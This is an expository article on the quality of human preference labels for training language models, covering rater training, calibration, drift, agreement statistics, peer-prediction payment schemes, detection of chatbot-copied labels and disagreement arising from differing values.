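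A cutoff of 75% can be stricter than it looks. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so many of them could have failed such a test on that material. For InstructGPT, screening did not visibly raise agreement. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group of unscreened raters from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't show that screening is useless, because Ouyang and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random and the test mainly targeted sensitivity to harmful content. It does show that raters can reach over 70% agreement without screening.

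Raters next work through practice items. Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to label a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, raters immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement. In the Apollo 11 case, a rater who picked A would learn that the team chose B because the user is going to repeat the claim.

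The lesson a rater takes from this depends on the other practice items. If every item sets a warm, wrong answer against a curt, correct one, a rater can pass by always choosing the curt answer. A whole cohort could then leave training with perfect practice scores and a new shared bias. The set therefore also needs pairs in which the warm answer is correct and pairs in which both answers are. Zhao recommends something similar for testing finished models, with short correct answers set against long wrong ones.

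### The calibration session

Practice teaches raters the cases that the team has foreseen, and calibration sessions cover the ones it hasn't. Each rater first labels the same items alone, because someone who hears a colleague's verdict may adopt it. The session leader then picks the items that raters disagreed on and asks for their reasons. After the discussion, the leader makes a ruling, adds it to the guidelines as a worked example, and gives the group new items to check whether they apply it correctly.

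Suppose six raters have judged the Apollo 11 pair and four chose A. Two of the four never noticed the mistake about Collins. The third noticed but thought it minor, and the fourth believed that "helpful" included calming the user. All four gave the same label, but only the last two misunderstood the standard. The first two need time and a reminder to check facts. Wang and colleagues learn some of these reasons without a meeting by having every rater justify each preference in a sentence or two.

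The leader rules that an error in a fact the user asked about outweighs tone. Coyne's distinctions help to show what such a ruling can settle. If raters are standing in for the developer, how much warmth should count is the developer's choice, so the leader's answer is correct by definition. The leader could still be wrong about who walked on the Moon, which is a matter of fact. If the team wants to know what users in general prefer, Coyne argues that neither an answer key nor high agreement is a suitable test. Defenders of disagreement take this objection much further.

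Discussion increases agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This doesn't show that their judgments became more accurate, because agreement could rise equally whether the discussions exposed real mistakes or a confident colleague persuaded the others.

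### Monitoring, removal and revision

Most projects collect only one label for many of their comparisons, so they have to give some comparisons to several raters to measure agreement. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each rater's items from a shared pool. They showed raters the cases where they had disagreed with others, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes arranged individual video calls. The researchers also labelled some items themselves to track how often each rater agreed with the researchers' labels.

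In *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, OpenAI's researchers completed about 100 comparisons that every rater also had to do. Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so a habit those five shared would have affected the model far out of proportion to their number.

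Researchers can retrain or remove a rater whose agreement falls, and Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest performers. They also found that leaving out the labels of raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model's accuracy. Random errors partly cancel out in training, so losing data may have hurt accuracy as much as the cleaner labels helped. Some of the raters who disagreed may also have been right. And if the labels used to measure accuracy came from the same pool of raters, the test could not have revealed a bias they all shared.

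Their majority-voting figures are weak evidence that some of the error was not random. Taking the most common label from three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had departed from the researchers independently, with the same chance on every item, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The shortfall could come from a bias the raters shared, or from pairs so close that the researchers themselves were unsure.

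Monitoring also shows where the guidelines need work. Ouyang and colleagues amended theirs when instructions were confusing or inconsistent. After each revision, however, older labels still follow the older rule. Stiennon and colleagues trained every new reward model on all the labels collected so far. If a team does this and makes its Apollo 11 ruling in the fourth week, three weeks of labels may still favor the warm answer. The team can relabel the affected items, or at least record which version of the guidelines each rater was using.

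### Rater drift

Raters' criteria can also change without anyone deliberately revising them. Stiennon and colleagues call this drift, and expect it to arise as new people join and existing raters gain experience. Ordinary agreement statistics may miss it, because if the whole group slowly becomes stricter about errors or fonder of short answers, its members will still agree with each other as much as before. Comparing raters' judgments with researchers' helps detect drift, unless the researchers have drifted too, perhaps because they share a chat room with the raters.

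A change in the labels doesn't necessarily mean that the raters have changed. Zhao points out that raters see different material as the model improves, so a rise in votes for long answers may only mean that the long answers got better. Stiennon and colleagues solved this by keeping one comparison fixed. In most batches, they included summaries from the same early model paired with reference summaries written by people, and they tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other. Because the two sources stayed the same, a steady change in that rate would have suggested that the raters were changing, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

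Such a check detects only fairly large shifts. If each batch contains 200 of these comparisons and raters split about evenly, the rate will often move by five points between batches by chance, and only a change of about ten would stand out. The check also covers only the qualities on which the two sources differ. To find out whether raters have learned to dislike warmth from the Apollo 11 ruling, a team would need to repeat pairs in which a warm and a curt answer are both correct. The check cannot detect a bias that raters had from the first day, because that bias causes no change between batches.

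### What the early projects reported

Anthropic took a much lighter approach than OpenAI. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They identified about 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, and chose whom to keep by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without filtering anyone by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as good a return as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

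| Project | Preparation of raters | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Short instructions, benchmark items through a vendor | Researcher and rater: about 40% (25% by chance) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Practice with feedback, chat room, calls | Researcher and rater: 77%; two researchers: 73% |
| *WebGPT* | Video, detailed instructions, paid trial | Researcher and rater: 74%; two raters: 73% |
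| Ouyang and colleagues | Screening, onboarding, chat room | Two screened raters: 72.6%; two unscreened: 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Raters' own intuitions, spot checks of writing | Researcher and rater: about 63% |

The figures in the table measure only agreement. Between OpenAI's first two projects, agreement rose from a kappa of about 0.2 to about 0.54, which looks like a large increase even after correcting for chance. But Stiennon and colleagues also used different models and a different way of collecting labels, and their 77% excludes comparisons on which someone was indifferent. Hands-on training probably accounts for some of the improvement, but nobody ran the project without it to measure how much. Anthropic's lower figure comes from open-ended conversations, which are harder to judge consistently than short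 summaries.

Anthropic's researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward honest answers, but raters often preferred answers with broken links, which they could have caught by clicking. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, so raters knew the standard but had no routine for applying it. For the same reason, a rule that accuracy outweighs warmth doesn't help a rater who never looks up Collins.

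Asking separate questions avoids some disputes. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference, and reports that agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. These gains, too, are only in agreement. With the Apollo 11 pair, nearly everyone who spots the error could agree that A is warmer and B more accurate. The developer then decides once, openly, how much each quality counts, instead of leaving that decision to each rater.

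### What dataset builders disclose now

Laboratories seldom publish their rater instructions. OpenAI published its full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Developers do publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but Lambert considers the link between such documents, the labels and the finished model largely unaudited. Dataset builders have been more open, and their reports show that agreement figures need careful interpretation.

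The three raters in *Play Favorites* scored single answers instead of comparing pairs. All three agreed 81% of the time, but their average Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.28. Agreement can be high while alpha is low when scores are highly skewed, as these were. If three raters each gave the top mark to a random 93% of answers, all three would agree about 80% of the time. Alpha was higher, at 0.47, on helpfulness and completeness.

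HelpSteer3 has the opposite problem, because it measured agreement after removing the largest disagreements. More than 6,400 raters took part, three to five per comparison, and Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, in which large disagreements count more than small ones. They kept only the three closest ratings for each comparison, then dropped comparisons on which those three differed by more than two points. If three raters picked at random from the scale's six points, the second rule alone would keep about 28% of comparisons, and weighted kappa on those would be roughly 0.8. HelpSteer3's raters surely did far better than chance, but the 0.89 doesn't show how much better. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw the same effect in real data, where dropping the 13% of pairs with the sharpest disagreement raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

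The HelpSteer3 labels also differ by vendor. Scale AI's raters, who handled general, science and coding questions, mostly called one answer clearly better. Translated's raters, who handled other languages, more often expressed slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the answers closer in quality. If training is the cause, Scale AI's raters share a habit that is not part of the published guidelines.

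## The view that honest judgement can be paid for without an answer key

Gold questions and calibration sessions depend on someone who already knows the right label. There may be no such person for tone, warmth or level of detail, and a rater whose standing depends on matching colleagues has a reason to guess what those colleagues will say. A third view of bad labels is that raters often reach a useful judgement but report something else because it pays better. The proposed remedy is peer prediction, which scores raters against each other instead of an answer key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places the choice of payment rule before reward model training, because the rule affects which preferences developers observe.

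In this work, a rater is honest if they report what they concluded, whether or not it is right. Designers try to make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that a rater who expects everyone else to be honest cannot earn more by doing anything else. They also assume that raters care only about pay, which leaves out anyone who misreports to steer the model.

### Why paying for agreement favours the popular answer

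The simplest rule pays a rater whenever their label matches a randomly chosen colleague's label on the same item. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a 2004 game in which two players typed words for the same picture and scored if the words matched. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. That player should type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. (The game's designers banned some common words to discourage safe guesses.)

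Preference labels have the same problem. Suppose raters on a project report that the longer answer is better 80% of the time. One rater reads a pair, favours the shorter answer, and thinks 35% of colleagues will agree. If a match pays 1, the rater expects to earn 0.35 by answering honestly and 0.65 by choosing the longer answer. Paying for simple agreement therefore rewards honesty only when raters believe they are in the majority.

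### Paying raters for what their answer predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution in 2005. Their rule treats each label as a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays for the forecast's accuracy. The rater only picks an answer, and the company works out the forecast that an honest rater with that opinion would make.

In the example, reporting "shorter" counts as forecasting a 35% chance that a colleague will choose the shorter answer. For the overall rate to be 20%, raters who favour the longer answer must put that chance at about 16%, so reporting "longer" counts as a 16% forecast. The payment is 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the colleague chooses the shorter answer and 0 otherwise. A rater who truly believes the chance is 35% expects to receive about 0.77 for reporting "shorter" and 0.74 for reporting "longer". Honesty now pays more even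 though the rater expects to be in the minority, and the company can widen the small gap by multiplying all payments by the same factor.

However, the company must know these beliefs in advance, and raters with the same opinion must share them. The rater's own judgement must also carry some information about the colleague's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI agents on research in economic theory, describes a scheme for honest grading that failed this last condition. It scored graders with a statistic that was independent of their own judgement, so it could not reward honesty.

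Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing beliefs from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An accurate prediction earns money, and so does an answer that turns out more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 35% of raters favour the shorter answer on this pair. Those raters predict that 35% of the group will favour it, the others predict 16%, and the geometric average that Prelec's formula uses is about 21%. "Shorter" scores ln(0.35 / 0.21), or about 0.50, while "longer" scores about −0.16. The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so someone who favours the shorter answer expects it to be more popular than the group as a whole predicts.

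The second question adds work to every item. Prelec's original version also needs a large group, and although later versions work with two or three people, many preference comparisons are labelled by only one. Few raters would understand the formula, so Prelec suggested assuring people that honesty pays best. Lehmann objects that the assurance is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold, and that most field tests of the truth serum have really tested the assurance. He concludes in his review that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these rules for practical use yet.

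*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also applies the idea to AI systems. One language model predicts another's answer with and without access to a third model's answer. The change in the prediction can measure how informative the third answer was.

### The Peer Truth Serum

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, do without the second question. Their Peer Truth Serum pays for matches, but a match on a rare answer earns more:

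payment for a match on answer a = c / R(a)

R(a) is the share of answers to similar items that were a, and c is a constant that the company chooses. In the example, an honest "shorter" has a 35% chance of earning c / 0.2, an average of 1.75c, while "longer" has a 65% chance of earning c / 0.8, an average of 0.81c.

The rater expects to earn more by answering honestly because they think the shorter answer is more popular on this pair (35%) than it usually is (20%). With two possible answers, this is the exact condition for honesty to earn more. It is much weaker than the condition under payment for simple agreement, where the rater would have to expect more than 50% of raters to choose the shorter answer. The rater's idea of what is usual must also roughly match the R that the company uses.

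Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, calculate R, the frequency of each answer, from the other workers' answers to the whole batch and subtract a fixed amount from every payment. In their example, the 40 answers to ten tasks are 50% a, 30% b, 10% c and 10% d. With the scaling constant set to 1, a worker who always says a matches half the time and earns 2 per match, which averages 1 before the subtraction of 1 and zero after it. A worker who always says d matches a tenth of the time and earns 10 per match, which also averages zero after the subtraction.

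A worker who solves a task can do better. On the task whose correct answer was d, three of the four earlier workers answered d. A new worker who also finds d can therefore expect 0.75 × 10 − 1, or 6.5, whereas answering a would lose 0.5. This makes guessing unprofitable without any gold question.

### Subtracting chance agreement

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found another way to make guessing worthless. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a rater gains 1 for matching a colleague on an item they share, and loses 1 if their label on a second item matches the colleague's label on a third. Two raters can agree about unrelated items only through general habits, such as usually choosing the longer answer, so the penalty cancels the reward for any agreement those habits produce. The numerator of Cohen's kappa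 similarly subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement.

A rater who always says "longer" matches an honest colleague 80% of the time on both kinds of item, and so earns nothing on average. If each label is equally likely to count towards the bonus or the penalty, the rater in the example gets 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 for an honest "shorter" and 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15 for conforming with "longer".

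Shnayder and colleagues extend the rule to questions with more than two answers. Their version, Correlated Agreement, treats two different labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. On a five-point preference scale, "much better" and "slightly better" could then count as agreement. The company has to know which labels go together, or estimate this from many items.

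*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) describes a payment rule that requires no such knowledge and, when there are two options, only four shared items. The rule splits the items into two batches and makes a two-by-two table of two raters' answers for each batch. For each table, it multiplies the counts along each diagonal and subtracts one product from the other. The payment is the product of the two differences. A rater who always gives the same answer makes both differences zero. A rater who reverses every label changes the sign of both, which leaves the payment unchanged, so the rule cannot distinguish honesty from consistent reversal.

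These corrections are harder to apply to preference labels than the 80/20 example suggests. If a team randomly swaps the sides on which answers appear, "left" and "right" each win about half the time. The Peer Truth Serum then pays 2c for any match, which again rewards simple agreement, and the rater expects 0.70c for honesty against 1.30c for conforming. To restore the correction, the team has to recode the labels as "longer" and "shorter", which it can do only if it already suspects that raters favour length.

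### A rule designed for comparisons

The multi-task rules also assume that items look alike before anyone reads them. Comparisons that have a response in common break this assumption, because someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z will probably prefer X to Z. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this pattern to set pay.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, X, Y and Z, and a rater reports that X beats Y. The company looks up how a second rater compared Y with Z and how a third compared X with Z. The first rater earns a bonus if the second preferred Z to Y, and pays a penalty if the third preferred Z to X. If the first rater did think X was better than Y, then X is probably strong and Y weak, so the bonus is more likely than the penalty.

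Suppose the rater puts these chances at 60% and 40%, and each bonus or penalty is worth 2. On average, an honest report earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, the opposite report loses 0.4, and a coin flip earns zero. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, but the company has to collect enough linked comparisons, which can require up to six times as many pairs as it planned.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, whom they selected for similar age and background to limit differences in taste. Over 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody ranked the sushi to earn these payments, so the test shows that the rule favours real preferences over random ones, but not that it would change anyone's behaviour.

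That selection matters because the theory assumes raters are alike before they see the items. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging language-model output, but concede that it may fail for polarised subjects such as politics. The assumption is safer for factual questions than for questions of taste. If some raters want brief answers and others want detail, a rater from one group whose pay depends on two raters from the other may earn more by misreporting.

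### Bonuses, luck and fairness

Under all of these rules, honesty gives a rater the best average score. Companies often prefer to pay a bonus above a pass mark, and Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that this can remove the incentive to be honest. Under the Peer Truth Serum, the highest score in the running example is 5c, for a match on "shorter". An honest rater gets it on 7% of items (20% × 35%), while a rater who always says "shorter" gets it on 20%. The honest rater still has the higher average, 1.19c against 1.00c, but a bonus reserved for top scores would favour the rater who always says "shorter".

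To prevent this, a company can hold a lottery for a fixed prize in which a higher score gives a rater a better chance of winning. Anyone who prefers winning to losing then wants the highest average score. But a single lottery adds a lot of luck. When the score is simple agreement over 100 items, the lottery makes it ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Splitting the items into groups and holding a small lottery for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

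Zhang, Pennock and colleagues also propose "enforced agreement", which fixes in advance how often each answer should appear in a rater's scored labels. If the target is 80 "longer" labels out of 100 and a rater gives 85, the company flips five of them at random before counting matches. Raters therefore gain nothing by choosing the popular answer more often. With two possible answers, they prove that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any required number of matches, provided that a colleague is more likely to choose an answer when the rater has chosen it. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, this rule combined with a bonus needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. The simulations used labels of chemical compounds and assumed that workers responded perfectly to incentives.

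Luck also makes pay unfair. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. In their simulations and real data from students grading each other's work, most peer-prediction rules poorly measured the quality of an individual's reports. The rules that measured it best were also the easiest to exploit, although adding a statistical model of the graders sometimes improved both measurement and resistance to exploitation.

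The running example has the same weakness. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest rater averages only 0.06 per item. Over 100 independent bonus-and-penalty draws, about one honest rater in six would still finish below zero, so a company that dismissed people with negative scores would lose many honest raters.

### Equilibria that pay better than honesty

Honest reporting may be an equilibrium without being the one that pays raters the most. If every rater gives the same answer regardless of the item, their reports contain no information, but no rater can earn more by being the only one to read carefully. The table compares the rules on the 80/20 example.

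| Payment rule | Honest "shorter" | Same rater says "longer" | Average if all are honest | Each rater, if all give one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.97 (all "longer") |
| Peer Truth Serum, R fixed in advance | 1.75c | 0.81c | 1.19c | 5.00c (all "shorter") |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |

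In the first three rows, raters who coordinate earn more than honest ones. The Peer Truth Serum is the most vulnerable to this because, with a fixed R, raters keep earning the premium for a rare answer even after everyone has switched to it. Taking R from the current batch removes this premium, as does subtracting chance agreement.

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people would find such equilibria in *Trick or Treat* (2014). As Lehmann recounts, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a simple game many times. In each round they received one of two signals, saw the possible earnings and reported one of two answers. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay reported more truthfully, so the incentive had reduced honesty.

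Faltings and colleagues reply that this was a repeated game requiring no real effort, unlike normal crowd work. Lehmann agrees that repetition made coordination easier, and adds that fixed pay had an unfair advantage because telling the truth took the players no effort.

The reply is only partly convincing for preference annotation, which takes effort but is also repetitive. Raters may label hundreds of items under the same rule and, on some projects, talk in a shared chat room. Shnayder and colleagues note that coordination did not seem to be a problem in Faltings's own experiment, but that the experiment offered many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on one. Preference raters often have only two answers to choose from.

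Raters may also drift towards a single answer without planning to. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider raters who form a graded opinion but have to report "high" or "low". In their example, each opinion is a number with a shared part and a personal part, and the average is zero. The company asks raters to report "high" if their number is above 0.1. A rater whose number is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that a colleague is above the line, so if raters are paid simply for agreeing, "low" pays better. If the raters closest to the line switch, the line in effect moves to perhaps 0.13, which gives the next group the same reason to switch, until eventually everyone reports "low".

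Subtracting chance agreement stops this slide, but in many cases the line between the two categories can settle in only one place, which the company doesn't choose. Guidelines often try to set such a line, for example how much warmth can excuse a small factual error, so a payment rule could move raters away from the written standard even if they understand it perfectly. Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting finer ratings and letting the company convert them into the final two categories, which gives it more control.

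### Shared shortcuts

The multi-task rules make honesty the most profitable equilibrium only if a rater's considered judgement is their sole source of information about an item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this condition often fails. A student grading an essay can see its length, formatting and spelling mistakes at a glance, and so can every other grader. Graders can coordinate on such cues even though the cues may reveal little about quality.

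Their proof concerns payment rules that use only raters' reports, with no prior information about how genuine judgements are distributed. If an easy cue follows the same statistical pattern as careful judgement, such a rule cannot distinguish reports based on one from reports based on the other, so it pays the same for both. Careful judgement also requires the effort of reading, so all raters are better off using the cue.

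In practice, raters may earn even more by following a cue. Suppose careful raters agree on 75% of pairs, roughly the rate that OpenAI's early projects reported, and the sides are shuffled. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 per item. If they all pick the longer answer instead, they agree every time and earn 0.50 without reading. Recoding the labels by length would remove this profit, but raters could then coordinate on bullet points or a confident tone. The rule in *Carrot and Stick* has the same weakness. Length is perfectly transitive, so raters who always chose the longer answer would earn as much as raters who agreed completely about quality.

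Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown would rely on expert audits alone. The company pays raters for agreeing with the expert on the audited items and pays a flat rate for the rest. They prove that this takes no more audits, and often fewer, than combining audits with any of the broadly applicable peer-prediction rules they examined.

For example, suppose careful reading costs the rater 5 cents per item and raises the chance of matching an expert from 50% to 75%. With a $1 bonus for matching on a checked item, careful reading covers its cost if the company checks at least 20% of items, since 0.20 × 0.25 × $1 is 5 cents. A $5 bonus would lower that minimum to 4%.

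Now suppose the company pays for the unchecked items by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at $1 per point, and all the other raters judge by length. A rater who starts to read loses 50 cents on each unchecked item. To make reading worthwhile for that rater, the company would have to check about 73% of items. Even if all the raters could switch at once, it would have to check 60% before reading paid better than judging by length. Peer prediction makes the problem worse here because it pays raters to judge the way the others do.

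This is a serious objection to the view, but the alternative relies on an expert's labels, which are the kind of answer key peer prediction was meant to avoid. Audits also remain weak on close calls.

### Detecting raters who submit a chatbot's labels

A chatbot gives raters an unusually good shortcut. Two raters who paste the same pair into similar models will often get the same label, and their agreement will count as good work under ordinary peer scoring. Detectors that rely on writing style can't catch this either, because a choice between A and B contains no writing.

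In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) adapt Correlated Agreement to this problem. The company first has a chatbot label the items, then groups them by the chatbot's answer. Within the group where the chatbot chose A, a rater who copied a similar chatbot will also have chosen A nearly every time. That rater's labels match colleagues' labels about as often on different items as on the same item, so the bonus and penalty cancel. Raters who read the answers can still agree about which items in the group the chatbot got wrong, and that agreement earns a positive score.

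They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts recruited through Prolific. Since nobody knew which raters had cheated, they replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label on 90% of items. The table shows the chance that a genuine rater outscores a cheat, where 50% is no better than guessing.

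| Scoring method | Average over mixes of cheats | Level exceeded in 90% of mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Correlated Agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Correlated Agreement adjusted for a chatbot's labels | 85% | 77% |

This is the most direct evidence that peer scores can help with preference data, because the items were real comparisons of AI answers. Chatbot labels for half the items were usually enough to beat the unadjusted score. Some genuine raters scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

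The method works best when the company's chatbot resembles the one that raters use. It also requires people to agree with each other in ways that the chatbot's labels don't explain. That condition held for the five models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but chatbots have improved greatly since. Before the adjustment, GPT-4's labels were already more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. The more closely a chatbot can reproduce human preferences, the harder it is to distinguish a careful rater's labels from copied ones. A careful rater who shares the chatbot's taste also earns little.

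The same adjustment could in principle remove the profit from any shortcut the company can measure. For length, the company would score raters only on agreement that length doesn't explain. But as with recoding the labels, the company must know which shortcut to look for.

### When the whole group is sincerely wrong

So far the raters have withheld what they knew. Suppose instead that 80% of them sincerely believe that the longer answer is better, even when the extra length is padding. Each of these raters expects about 84% of colleagues to agree. The Peer Truth Serum offers them 1.05c for saying "longer" and 0.81c for saying "shorter", so they earn more by honestly reporting their mistaken judgement. The other rules also reward the mistake, because they compare each report only with other reports affected by the same bias.

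These rules can still correct a bias in what raters say. If many raters privately prefer the shorter answer but expect the group to choose the longer one, paying for honesty could reveal that the majority for the longer answer was smaller than it looked. The rules can also encourage effort where careful work exposes a mistake, as in an experiment by Faltings and colleagues in which workers counted objects in a photograph after a misleading hint. Neither effect helps if raters read carefully and still reach the same wrong conclusion.

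Peer prediction can discourage a rater from choosing the answer they know is accurate. Suppose the longer answer contains a subtle false claim that only 10% of raters would notice. A rater who notices it, and realises how few others will, can expect to earn 0.10 × c / 0.2, or 0.5c, for choosing the accurate answer and 0.90 × c / 0.8, or about 1.13c, for choosing the false one.

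## The view that disagreement is information that training and checks can erase

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. In answer A, the chatbot expresses hope that the user's faith will bring them strength. In answer B, it says that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example like this to show how users' values can differ. A religious rater might read both answers closely, understand the guidelines, report honestly and still choose A when most other raters choose B. Better pay or clearer instructions would not change that choice, and arguably should not change it.

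On a fourth view of rater judgements, many disagreements come from values, background or real ambiguity in the request. A team that trains and filters its raters until they all pick the same response has replaced some of their views with its own. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image-labelling work, found that workers interpreting unclear data mostly asked themselves "what would the client want?" High agreement among such workers may show only that they all guessed the client's wishes. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) adds that majority voting suppresses minority viewpoints even when raters express them freely. If 20% of raters choose response A and the rest choose B, the majority label records only B.

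### Applying a rule or reporting a view

In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one rule set out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views, as in a survey. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and want teams to choose one approach openly. Otherwise the labels reflect neither people's beliefs nor a consistent rule.

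In one experiment, 60 people randomly assigned to three groups judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. The first group gave their personal opinions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition, and reached 0.15. People in the third group seem to have fallen back on their own views. Preference guidelines that ask for "helpful" answers without saying how to weigh warmth against accuracy probably have a similar effect. The experiment measured only agreement, not whether the detailed rules produced better labels.

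Whether a quality practice makes sense depends on which kind of annotation the team wants.

| Practice | If raters should apply the team's rule | If raters should report their own views |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed guidelines | Define the right answer | Should explain the question only |
| Calibration session | Teaches the team's rulings | Overwrites the views the team wants to collect |
| Gold question on a matter of judgement | Tests whether the rater has learned the rule | Tests whether the rater agrees with whoever wrote the key |
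| Gold question on a checkable fault | Tests care and knowledge | Tests care and knowledge |
| Instructed check or repeat item | Tests reading or consistency | Tests reading or consistency |
| Agreement monitoring | Gives a rough measure of quality | Shows how contested the items are |
| Peer prediction | Rewards the group's reading of the rule | May underpay honest raters with unusual tastes |

A company can have good reasons to want its own rule applied. A social media platform, for example, needs moderators to enforce its policy even when they disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues also point out that written rules let outsiders see and dispute the belief behind the labels, although this works only if the company publishes the rules. The objection is strongest against a team that trains its raters to follow a house standard and then describes the result as what people prefer.

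### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* classifies the causes of disagreement in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and raters diverged on 39% of them. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded every cause that seemed to apply, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
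|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Two smaller categories, also about refusals, each account for 5% or less. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why refusals cause disagreement there but hardly any in HelpSteer2. The mix of causes therefore depends on what a project asks its raters to judge.

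The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. The table only partly supports this. An observer can see that one answer is longer but not whether the rater cared about length or clicked at random, so a careless label on a pair of unequal length may look like a dispute about length. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6, which means they disagreed somewhat about the causes. Even so, the classification makes it hard to treat all disagreement as noise.

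### How far preferences differ between people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide differences within each country. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers, three of which the researchers had written or selected to express different values. In every country, some people leaned towards traditional answers and others towards secular ones, with most near the middle. English answers from 21 language models fell in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores.

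The survey used answers chosen to differ in values, so it doesn't show how often such differences affect ordinary comparisons. It does show that minority views can be lost before any rater starts work. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets had no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasizing security. A rater who would have chosen such an answer can't, and no later check on the labels will reveal the missing preference. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

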